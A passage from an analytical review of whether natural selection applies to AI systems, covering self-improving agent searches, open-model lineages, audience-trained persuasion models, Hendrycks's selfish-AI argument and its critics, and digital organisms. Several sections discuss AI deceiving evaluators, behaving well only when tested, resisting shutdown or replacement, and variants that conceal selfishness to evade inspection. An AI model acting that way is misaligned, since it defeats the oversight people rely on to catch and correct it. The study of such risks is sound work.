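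Pope attributes the human jump to a peculiarity of evolution. Animals in each generation go through billions of steps of learning, but the results are lost when they die. Selection slightly changes the mix of traits, and the next generation starts again. Once humans could use culture to pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate, because gradient descent stores the results of learning directly in weights that developers keep. He concludes that forecasters should not use evolution at all to estimate how fast AI will develop.

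Some animals, however, were already passing on what they learned before humans appeared. Young songbirds learn their songs from adults, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects instead to the conclusion, arguing that even a full explanation of one development in human history is no reason to exclude evolution from every argument about AI. The same standard would rule out most forecasts from comparable cases, since the mechanism is rarely exactly the same in both.

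That objection is fair, but a narrower form of Pope's challenge still stands. Anyone who cites the human jump should name the barrier that AI would overcome. One possible barrier is that developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so whatever it works out in one conversation is lost unless someone stores it or trains on it. Removing that limit might speed up progress, but we cannot learn how much from human history.

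### Searching for agents by benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to evolution than a training run does, because it keeps a population. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, such proofs are impossible for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with tests on a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks for scoring AI systems.

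They started with one coding agent, made of a language model with fixed weights and some software that let it run commands and edit files. The search then repeated this loop:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance, having many working offspring lowers it, and no chance is ever zero.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
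3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original agent. A single run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The top score on a small test probably reflects some luck as well as ability.

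But most of the gain seems to be real. The best agent from the SWE-bench search had learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing whole ones, and to make several attempts and choose between them. It also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9% even though the search hadn't used that benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model.

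Two comparisons help explain why the search worked. In one, the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the program had no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad change could hold back every later version. Two of the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring agent so far would have discarded them.

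The search meets Lewontin's conditions because agents differ in their code, children inherit most of their parent's code, and agents with high scores tend to leave more offspring. But the variation is directed, because each parent analyzes its own failures before proposing a change. The rule for choosing parents also differs from natural selection, since by design it gives agents that already have many offspring a lower chance of being chosen again.

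Researchers disagree about who controls this process. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls the Darwin Gödel Machine the most striking of their examples but disagrees with them about it, because people chose the benchmarks, success on them largely decides which agents reproduce, and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

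Boudry is right that people set the criteria. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not change them. But controlling the test doesn't give a breeder control over every trait that passes it. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify undesirable behaviour over successive generations. They found no sign of harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolated environments with strict time limits.

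Later systems have changed different parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring an agent together with all its descendants (its *clade*). This suits a search in which poorly performing agents can have excellent descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The survey describes this agent as evolving, but there is no selection in Lewontin's sense because only a single agent is changing.

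*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents, which lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This change is the most relevant to the dispute over control because it takes another decision away from humans. But being able to change how it improves does not yet let an agent decide what counts as an improvement.

### Families of open-weight models

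Once a developer releases a model's weights, thousands of other people can produce descendants of the model. Most of this happens on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models there and drew family trees from the labels that link each model to its parent. A child may be a fine-tuned version of its parent, a compressed copy, or the parent with a small set of extra weights. Some models are *merges* of several parents.

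One modest example is the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, which has 147 members over five generations. IBM's original has eighteen direct descendants, but only two of them have descendants of their own. Some other families span nearly 40 generations.

To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues used each model's description on the site, which covers details such as its licence, languages and tasks, as a stand-in for DNA. They compared the words in pairs of descriptions, giving more weight to rare words. For this analysis they included only fine-tuned models, not merges, so every child had a single parent.

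Relatives were considerably more alike than random pairs, as Lewontin's heredity condition requires, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would normally produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten of them at random, each child shares 90 traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about 81 with each other. If every child instead makes the same ten changes, the siblings share all 100 traits with each other and still only 90 with the parent. The real families must lie between these extremes, with enough shared changes to make siblings more alike than parent and child.

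Laufer and colleagues then traced the direction of particular changes. In about 15% of 320,065 cases, a child had a different licence from its parent. They found an order for the 20 most common licences that accounted for 84% of these changes. Licences generally changed from restrictive commercial ones to more open ones, sometimes apparently in violation of the parent's licence. Descendants also listed fewer languages and drifted towards English. Their documentation was about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of it contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

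Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to pressures from the market and from developers' habits, which may be correct. But each trend is a difference between parent and child models, so it belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation and is not evidence of selection. To find selection, someone would have to check whether models with open licences have more descendants than similar models with restrictive ones. The dataset is public, so this could be done.

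Anyone who tries will have to decide what counts as success. FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, had the most models derived directly from it on the site, but the most downloaded model was a filter that detects explicit images. As with cornets, the most used design is not necessarily the one that most influences later designs.

Descriptions are also an imperfect substitute for the models themselves. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model for English customers may list only English, although the model can still write French. Two siblings may look alike because their makers used software that filled in the same template. The data include only the relationships that developers recorded, and changes to the website may have affected what they reported. The study is therefore strong evidence that open models have lineages, but weaker evidence about how abilities change from a model to its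 descendants.

Control over copying is more widely spread here than in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when copying is easy and many users, hobbyists and competitors shape what succeeds, the result looks less like husbandry and more like ecology. Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding, as when medieval farmers produced their crop varieties without a central plan. He thinks that having diverse breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one type.

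The Hugging Face data only partly support that last point. Thousands of independent developers produced a great variety of models, but they also changed licences, languages and documentation in much the same directions. Independent developers can converge if they share customers, tools or a reluctance to write documentation. These trends show that control by many people does not guarantee varied outcomes, but none of them suggests that models are escaping human control.

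### Competing for an audience

Developers also change their models in response to what users like. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when the only measure of success is winning an audience. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each task, they used 1,024 real examples for training and another 1,024 for testing.

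For every example, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on the messages and each chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of them preferred. In a variant called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the comments. El and Zou then compared messages from the trained and original models, and used GPT-4o to check them for harmful content.

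Training usually made the messages more popular. With text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's in about 56% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Harmful content usually increased as well, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. These are the percentages of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
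|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign messages | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

A trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. It also reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78.

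The headline figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it is. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's disinformation fell as its posts became more popular. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that those numbers come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two runs the rates were identical before and after training.

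El and Zou got weaker results with a second simulated audience, whose members they described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of by biography. Populism and misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 19.3% and 18.0% respectively. But disinformation in campaign messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. The increase in harmful content therefore depends on the audience, even when the same model simulates every member.

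El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions from the original and trained Llama models. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that training on an artificial audience can make a sales pitch more attractive to humans. It does not show that humans would accept the false claims, because the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. A real customer can return the watch case, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may use outside knowledge to penalise fabrication.

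Simulated audiences are better suited to testing a mechanism than to measuring its effect in a real market. They let researchers hold the model and the product constant and change only the training. Simulated audiences could become more realistic if people start using AI agents to shop for them, since real customers would then be models too. But an audience played by one model may favour that model's style, and simulated voters don't remember broken promises from one election to the next.

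The experiment resembles a market less than its title suggests. The two competing messages came from the same model, and no model was eliminated. The messages varied, and the model inherited a tendency to write more like the winning ones. The audience selected the winners, while El and Zou controlled the training and the copying. The result also differs from the mismatch that worries Yudkowsky, in which a system acquires goals other than the one it was trained on. If the silicone claim helped to win customers, the training rewarded it, and the fault lay in the training objective.

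A real market would add several more rounds of selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that even if AI companies favour docile models, platforms may later favour whatever holds attention or gets past filters. Boudry replies that people would still be doing the breeding, for purposes such as profit. AI companies can also refuse some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it blocks training on election content. They met no comparable restriction on sales pitches or social media posts.

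## Would competition produce selfish AI?

A company that refuses to train its models in certain ways may lose customers to a rival with fewer scruples. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that pressure of this kind could end with humanity losing control of its future. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and several later papers on AI evolution start from his. His argument runs as follows:

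1. AI systems vary, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Competition between companies and between states weakens the safety measures that might otherwise control the outcome.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the exceptions in biology do not extend to relations between AI systems and humans.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

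Hendrycks thinks competition is likely, though not certain, to produce selfish AI by default. His conclusion is about the whole population of AI systems, so one careful laboratory could not prevent this outcome. If some developers build altruistic systems, he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. The lions don't intend to spread their genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would be outcompeted.

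His examples of selfish AI vary widely. One system pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to pursue its real aims. Another is so charming that its users would be outraged if anyone deleted it. He also counts a system that automates a task and leaves people jobless as selfish, even if it has no concept of humans.

Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness makes his conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. Spreadsheet software that put bookkeepers out of work would count as selfish, but people don't worry that it will resist being uninstalled. Boudry and Friederich, who wrote the main reply to Hendrycks, use a narrower definition for advanced systems, in which a system is selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. Competition could easily produce job-destroying software without producing any AI that is selfish in this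 narrower sense.

### How selfish traits might spread

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects many different systems because armies, companies and individuals need different things. He also expects new systems to resemble old ones, even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse successful designs, data and training environments.

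He then asks which traits would help a system spread. Being useful would help, but so would merely appearing useful. Acquiring money or influence could help too, since a system with more resources can do more for its owner. Being hard to switch off could also help. Suppose a company has two AI systems, one that it can turn off at any time and another that half its departments rely on every day. When the company next cuts costs, it will probably drop the first, even if no manager ever wanted an AI that was hard to remove.

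That seems plausible, and many offices keep old software for the same reason. But a system's survival in one office does not put copies of it in others. New customers may avoid a product because they have heard it is hard to get rid of.

Hendrycks illustrates the effect of competition with a story in which one company tells its AI agents not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agents not to get *caught* breaking the law. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. Meanwhile, people check the agents' work less and less as months pass without a mistake, because checking costs money.

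His historical evidence is that as AI systems improved, their developers understood them less. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then picked up abilities that their makers discovered only after releasing the models.

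This history supports the claim that developers will trade transparency for performance, but it is not evidence that the systems became more selfish, since neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero had a goal of preserving itself. At most, developers would now find it harder to notice selfishness if it appeared.

### Why kinship and reciprocity might not help

Animals do sometimes help one another at a cost to themselves, so Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms could make AI systems kind to humans. One is *kin selection*. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

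*r* × *B* > *C*

Here *C* is what the helper loses, *B* is what the relative gains, and *r* measures how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so kin selection favours helping if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. (Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but his conclusion holds.) Humans and AI systems are unrelated, so *r* is zero and no benefit to humans could be large enough for kin selection to favour AI systems that help them. Two near-copies of the same AI would have an *r* close to 1, so if kin selection affected AI at all, it would favour AI systems that help each other, possibly against humans.

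*Reciprocity* is helping in the expectation of a return, from the recipient or from others who hear about it. Hendrycks thinks that it could lead AI systems to cooperate with humans while humans have something to offer, but that far more capable systems would gain little from doing so. He compares this to how people often help strangers but rarely cooperate with ravens. He also rejects *group selection*, in which cooperative groups outcompete uncooperative ones, because a group of AI systems would keep humans only if they made the group more effective.

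Hendrycks also doesn't count on intelligence to make AI systems moral. For that to protect us, reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and AI systems would have to act on them. He thinks each of these might be true, but that it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three.

The argument about reciprocity is weaker for the near future, because people have a great deal to offer an AI system as long as they control the electricity, the chips and the decision to make another copy. His list of mechanisms also omits selective breeding. People bred dogs to be friendly to humans, even though dogs are not our relatives and their friendliness does not depend on calculating what they will get in return.

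### Blind selection and breeding

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that natural selection applies to AI, he needs only the minimal sense, which covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding. To show that it favours selfishness, he relies on what we know about *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. But a process can meet Lewontin's conditions without having the usual results of blind selection.

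Their main counterexample is the dog. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or at least stopped them from reproducing. This selection was as harsh as any in the wild, yet it made many breeds meek.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release.

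In a popular account of the argument he made with Friederich, Boudry admits that domestication has limits. Dogs still bite and resist going to the vet, and cattle still resist slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. AI may be easier to domesticate, since it did not evolve in the wild for millions of years. But language models learn from text written by people, who have a strong survival instinct and often write about it.

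Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he explains that he ignores the distinction between artificial and natural selection because competition constrains the people who do the selecting. A company chooses what keeps it in business, which may not be what its managers prefer or what is safest. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

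Competition does limit what AI developers can choose to build, whatever their own preferences, but that does not settle which traits will win. A greyhound breeder who wants to stay in business has to produce fast dogs, whatever he thinks of racing. He does not have to produce dogs that bite their owners, and would soon lose customers if he did. To predict selfish AI from market competition, one would have to show that selfishness, or something that reliably comes with it, helps AI sell.

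Hendrycks also writes that once the basic conditions hold, the only remaining question is how intense the selection will be. He expects it to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different kinds, and if economic or international competition is fierce. But the intensity of selection doesn't determine which traits it favors. If customers reward obedience, fiercer competition should make AI systems more obedient.

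*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) broadly agrees with Boudry and Friederich. It argues that because people select AI for usefulness, they make it submissive and *sycophantic*, meaning it flatters its users and agrees with them. The danger on this view is that chatbots will confirm the beliefs of people who are already deluded or distressed and make those beliefs more extreme.

Hendrycks also predicted sycophancy, as one way for a system to appear more useful than it is. Both sides therefore expect competition to produce flattering AI, but they disagree about what follows. A flattering system could make people so dependent that they refuse to switch it off, as Hendrycks fears. But users could just as easily abandon it for one that flatters them better, and selection for flattery would not make it resist being replaced.

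### Does competition erode safety?

Boudry and Friederich's historical examples are aviation and nuclear power, two dangerous technologies that became safer in competitive industries. Airlines that neglect safety may lose passengers or even go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. In nuclear power, estimates of how often a reactor core would be damaged fell over the decades, and it became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. Early critics had predicted that rival operators would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly.

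Hendrycks also uses aviation, but to argue for regulation. He reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years, and credits the federal agency that must approve new aircraft before they enter service. He adds that governments wrote many of aviation's rules only after fatal accidents, and thinks they may not be able to learn this way with AI.

These examples refute the claim that competition *must* make a technology more dangerous, but they don't show that competition made planes and reactors safe. Boudry and Friederich themselves list the conditions that mattered, including customers who care about safety, strict regulation and liability laws. Airlines also have an unusual advantage, since a crash is hard to hide and kills the customers. A persuasive chatbot might harm people who never used it, and the harm might take years to notice.

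*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what competition does to AI. The experiment ran populations of twenty AI agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their *system prompts*, the instructions that tell a model how to behave. In each round, every agent tackled the same difficult arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer. Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model write a variation of that agent's prompt, and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent.

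Pilgrim and colleagues set up two markets. In one, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every *token*, or fragment of text, that they produced. These are the averages over ten runs of each:

| | Accuracy, first round → last | Tokens per answer, first round → last |
|---|---|---|
| Market that fined errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |

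The second market did not reward accuracy. Agents that worked through the arithmetic in writing got more answers right but used more tokens, so accuracy collapsed when selection against long answers removed the correct ones too. In a comparison without payments, where the program removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with so few runs this could have been chance. Random rewriting of the prompts therefore does not explain the collapse. Scheming does not explain it either, because the agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory.

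Hendrycks can cite this as a case in which competition destroyed a valuable quality that nobody meant to sacrifice. Safety could be lost in the same way if safe systems are slower or more expensive. But the experiment supports Boudry and Friederich on the direction of selection, since the same initial prompt led to very accurate or very inaccurate agents depending on what the market charged for. The token market was also unrealistic because it paid full price for wrong answers. A customer who could check the arithmetic would soon stop paying, so the result is most worrying for work that customers cannot check.

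### Where the comparison with breeding is weakest

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft and reactors, partly because of its generality. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, and can design rules around them. AI could do harm in many unrelated ways, from helping someone make a biological weapon to concentrating political power, and regulators may not anticipate them all. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with many uses also has to pass many kinds of tests, and they see no reason why this variety should favour selfishness.

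Another difference is opacity. Nuclear engineers understand how a reactor works, but developers cannot fully explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Boudry and Friederich answer that for most of history, breeders shaped animals and plants to their purposes without knowing anything about the molecular basis of inheritance. They admit that experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. This helps Hendrycks more than they seem to allow, because the breeders did not intend to make potatoes poisonous. People could discover the poison by eating the potatoes, but an AI that behaved badly only in rare situations might pass every test before release.

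Military AI is the clearest case in which domesticated does not mean safe. An army might select the systems that are best at killing, just as some breeders selected dogs for fighting. In his popular account, Boudry argues that even rival states would not want weapons that turn on their makers. That is surely true, but states might still accept the risk. Hendrycks imagines leaders who are certain they will lose a war unless they give their AI more autonomy, and who put the chance of losing control of it at 10%. They might well go ahead, even though they never selected for disobedience.

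### Pretending to be tame

Unlike wolves bred for gentleness, an AI system might work out which traits its developers are looking for and pretend to have them. Developers have good reasons to build systems that understand their own situation, including how people test them, since such systems should be more capable. A selfish system with this understanding could behave well during tests and pursue its own aims afterwards. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests and allowed more pollution on the road.

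Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish, aware system would try to subvert its own domestication. But they say this objection threatens to make the argument circular, because a system would need a selfish motive to fake good behaviour, and the argument was supposed to explain how that selfishness arises. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would also have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. A system could still become deceptive in a single leap, which might be catastrophic, but natural selection would not be the cause.

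The charge of circularity works against an argument about where selfishness comes from, but it is less effective against one about which variants spread. If faulty training occasionally produces a slightly selfish system, selection can act on that system whatever caused the selfishness, just as natural selection can act on a mutation whatever caused it. Testing would then remove the visibly selfish systems and leave those whose selfishness goes undetected. This could happen even if no system understood the tests.

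The first selfish systems might also come from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave it out of their paper. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures but thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. The two don't fully agree, and according to Boudry, Friederich now worries less about evolution producing selfish AI but still worries about other routes to disaster.

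### Putting numbers on the argument

Much of this dispute concerns quantities that neither side has estimated. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics are full of them.

Cowen wanted a model to include two simple assumptions: that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, and that people can use *principal-agent contracts*, which reward an agent for its results when the employer cannot fully observe its work. Such contracts would work only on an AI that wanted something people could give or withhold, so Hendrycks's doubt about how long we will have anything to offer applies here too.

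The effect of people's choices is easier to model. Suppose, as an invented example, that an ordinary AI system leaves one copy of itself per generation and that a selfish variant leaves 10% more, perhaps because it is harder to replace. In each generation, developers detect and withdraw a share *p* of the selfish copies. A selfish system then leaves, on average,

1.10 × (1 − *p*)

copies. The selfish variant becomes more common only if this number is greater than 1, which means that *p* must be below 1 − 1/1.10, or about 9.1%.

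If developers catch 5% of the selfish copies, each selfish system leaves 1.045 copies on average, and a variant that began as 1% of the population would make up half of it after about 104 generations. If they catch 15%, the average is 0.935, and the number of selfish systems halves about every ten generations. Selfishness has the same natural advantage in both cases, so whether it spreads depends on how many selfish copies developers catch.

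The share of selfish systems that developers would have to catch depends on the size of those systems' advantage. If selfish systems left twice as many copies as ordinary ones, developers would have to catch more than half of them, and if they left ten times as many, more than 90%. False alarms raise the required share. If selfish systems left 10% more copies and inspectors mistakenly withdrew 5% of the ordinary systems, inspectors would need to catch about 13.6% of the selfish ones to stop their share from growing.

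So far, *p* has been constant, but selection will lower it if some selfish variants hide better than others. Suppose that developers catch 15% of the openly selfish copies but only 5% of those that conceal their selfishness. Concealment takes effort, so the concealers leave 8% more copies than ordinary systems instead of 10%. The concealers average 1.08 × 0.95, or 1.026, so they spread while the openly selfish systems die out.

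Developers could easily miss this change. If there are 1,000 openly selfish systems and 10 concealers at the start, and the number of ordinary systems stays constant, the total number of selfish systems falls from 1,010 to about 64 over the first 60 generations. The developers might reasonably think they have nearly eliminated selfish systems, but most of those 64 are concealers. Their numbers keep growing, and after about 180 generations there are more selfish systems than at the start. To stop this growth, the developers would have to catch more than 7.4% of the concealers. Catching more of the openly selfish systems would not help.

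Harris (2026) gives a similar warning using a more general model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Programs design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Humans therefore control fitness, as breeders do, but not the new designs. Fitness need not rise, because a program might design a worse successor, which might design a worse one still. Harris proves that the population will concentrate at the highest fitness it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself.

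He then supposes that a program gains fitness both from being useful and from deceiving the humans who evaluate it. If the two gains add together, selection favours both usefulness and deception. The evaluators are in the breeder's position, but this does not protect them because they reward deception without knowing it. The result would change if they caught deception often enough that it lowered a program's fitness, as in the example of withdrawals.

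Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that there is no human judge to fool. This would help where such a task exists, but nobody has one that measures whether a system is safe, and the arithmetic market shows what can happen to a quality the criteria leave out. Harris's programs also cannot communicate with one another or adjust their designs to what humans do, so the model does not cover a system that studies its evaluators.

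*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models interacting human and AI populations, which is closer to what Cowen asked for. It finds that selection can favour a mixture of self-directed behaviour and behaviour that benefits humans, because a mixture may grow faster in the long run. Suppose that self-directed behaviour triples a lineage's size in good years and cuts it to a fifth in bad years, while helpful behaviour gives 10% growth every year. Over one good year and one bad year, a purely self-directed lineage shrinks by 40%, a purely helpful one grows by 21%, and one that divides itself equally between the two each year grows by about 33%. So even if helpful behaviour is advantageous, it does not follow that all AI systems will become helpful.

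### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks does not think selfish AI is inevitable, and he proposes several overlapping safeguards because he expects each to have weaknesses. Some safeguards concern the AI systems themselves. Developers could give an AI a *moral parliament*, a simulated debate in which delegates for different moral theories bargain over what to do. They could also add an *artificial conscience*, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and look inside neural networks for signs of deception.

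In the withdrawals example, better inspection would raise *p*, and would be especially valuable if it exposed systems that behave well only when tested. A conscience built into every copy would instead affect the transmission term of the Price equation, as the developers' cuts to flattery did in the earlier example.

His other remedies concern institutions. He suggests an *AI Leviathan*, a group of cooperating AI systems that would stop any single system from seizing power. He admits this would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and would be catastrophic if the group turned against humans. He also calls for regulation and more AI safety research. He would avoid giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would make it harder to remove dangerous systems. Above all, he wants companies and states to cooperate to reduce the pressure to compete.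 In the example, this would shrink the 10% advantage, so even mediocre inspection might be enough.

Boudry and Friederich have less reason to fear ordinary competition, but they accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AI systems competed for survival and resources over many generations without human supervision, they too would expect the systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They therefore insist that people must stay in control of which systems are copied, a safeguard whose durability Boudry debated in 2026 with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry after their paper on "evolvable AI", as he recounts in *What Does AI Want?*

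## AI systems that reproduce without human control

Boudry and Friederich call it "going feral" when domesticated AI systems start to reproduce without human supervision. The closest experiments have used much simpler software. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built *digital organisms*, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer without anyone choosing which ones get copied.

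### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, regretted that biology had only ever studied one example of life, the life on earth. He made a second example in a simulated world called Tierra. He began with a single program of 80 instructions that did nothing except reproduce. The world then ran as follows:

1. The program measured its own length and copied itself, one instruction at a time, to another place in the computer's memory.
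2. A "time slicer" shared out processor time evenly among all the programs.
3. Random changes to the memory produced mutants.
4. A "reaper" made room for new programs by removing the oldest ones or those that had made the most errors, as the University of Delaware Messenger explained.

A program's success depended only on how many copies it left before the reaper removed it, because Ray set no task and gave no rewards. Since every program got the same amount of processor time, a shorter one could copy itself sooner.

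Parasites soon appeared. These programs had lost too much of their code to reproduce alone, but they could use a neighbouring program's copying instructions. A parasite half as long as its host could make roughly two copies in the time the host needed for one. Hosts later evolved immunity, some parasites evolved ways around it, and *hyper-parasites* emerged that exploited other parasites. Ray counted tens of thousands of types of self-replicating program descended from one ancestor. Ray (1995) adds that cooperation and cheating also emerged without anyone planning them.

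The parasites were selfish in Hendrycks's broad sense, although they had no intentions and hardly any abilities. They could not take over completely, because a memory full of parasites would contain no working instructions for copying, and reproduction would stop.

This result also appears outside Tierra. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes a model in which self-copying programs kept turning into new parasites by losing part of their code. The new parasites still resembled the programs they came from, which helped them get past defences that relied on telling self from non-self. The self-copying programs still dominated the process, because their method of copying could evolve.

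In 1993, Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown designed Avida, which was inspired by Tierra but changed two of its rules. Each program normally has its own protected memory, so its neighbours cannot run its code. Programs can also get extra processor time by completing logical tasks that the researchers set. A program that solves a task may leave more copies even if the code for the task makes it longer, so abilities that play no direct part in copying can still evolve.

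An animal breeder usually decides both which traits to select for and which individuals reproduce. In Avida, researchers choose which traits to reward, but the programs copy themselves. A regulator who set the criteria for AI systems but let them copy themselves would be in a similar position.

These worlds are poor guides to what a feral AI would be like. Their programs cannot escape, because they run only on a simulated computer with its own machine language. They have no customers to please and no owner who might shut them down to save money. A leading AI model is far larger and needs expensive chips, and somebody has to pay for its electricity. Most importantly, Ray wrote the ability to reproduce into the first program. Tierra therefore shows what may happen once software copies itself freely, but not how likely software built for other purposes is to start doing so.

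### When AI becomes evolvable

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems could soon reproduce without human control. They call AI *evolvable* if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think several current trends are moving AI in that direction, including evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, learning rules that improve themselves, and agents that reward or deploy themselves. They also suggest that evolvable AI could become a major transition in evolution, comparable to the rise of multicellular life.

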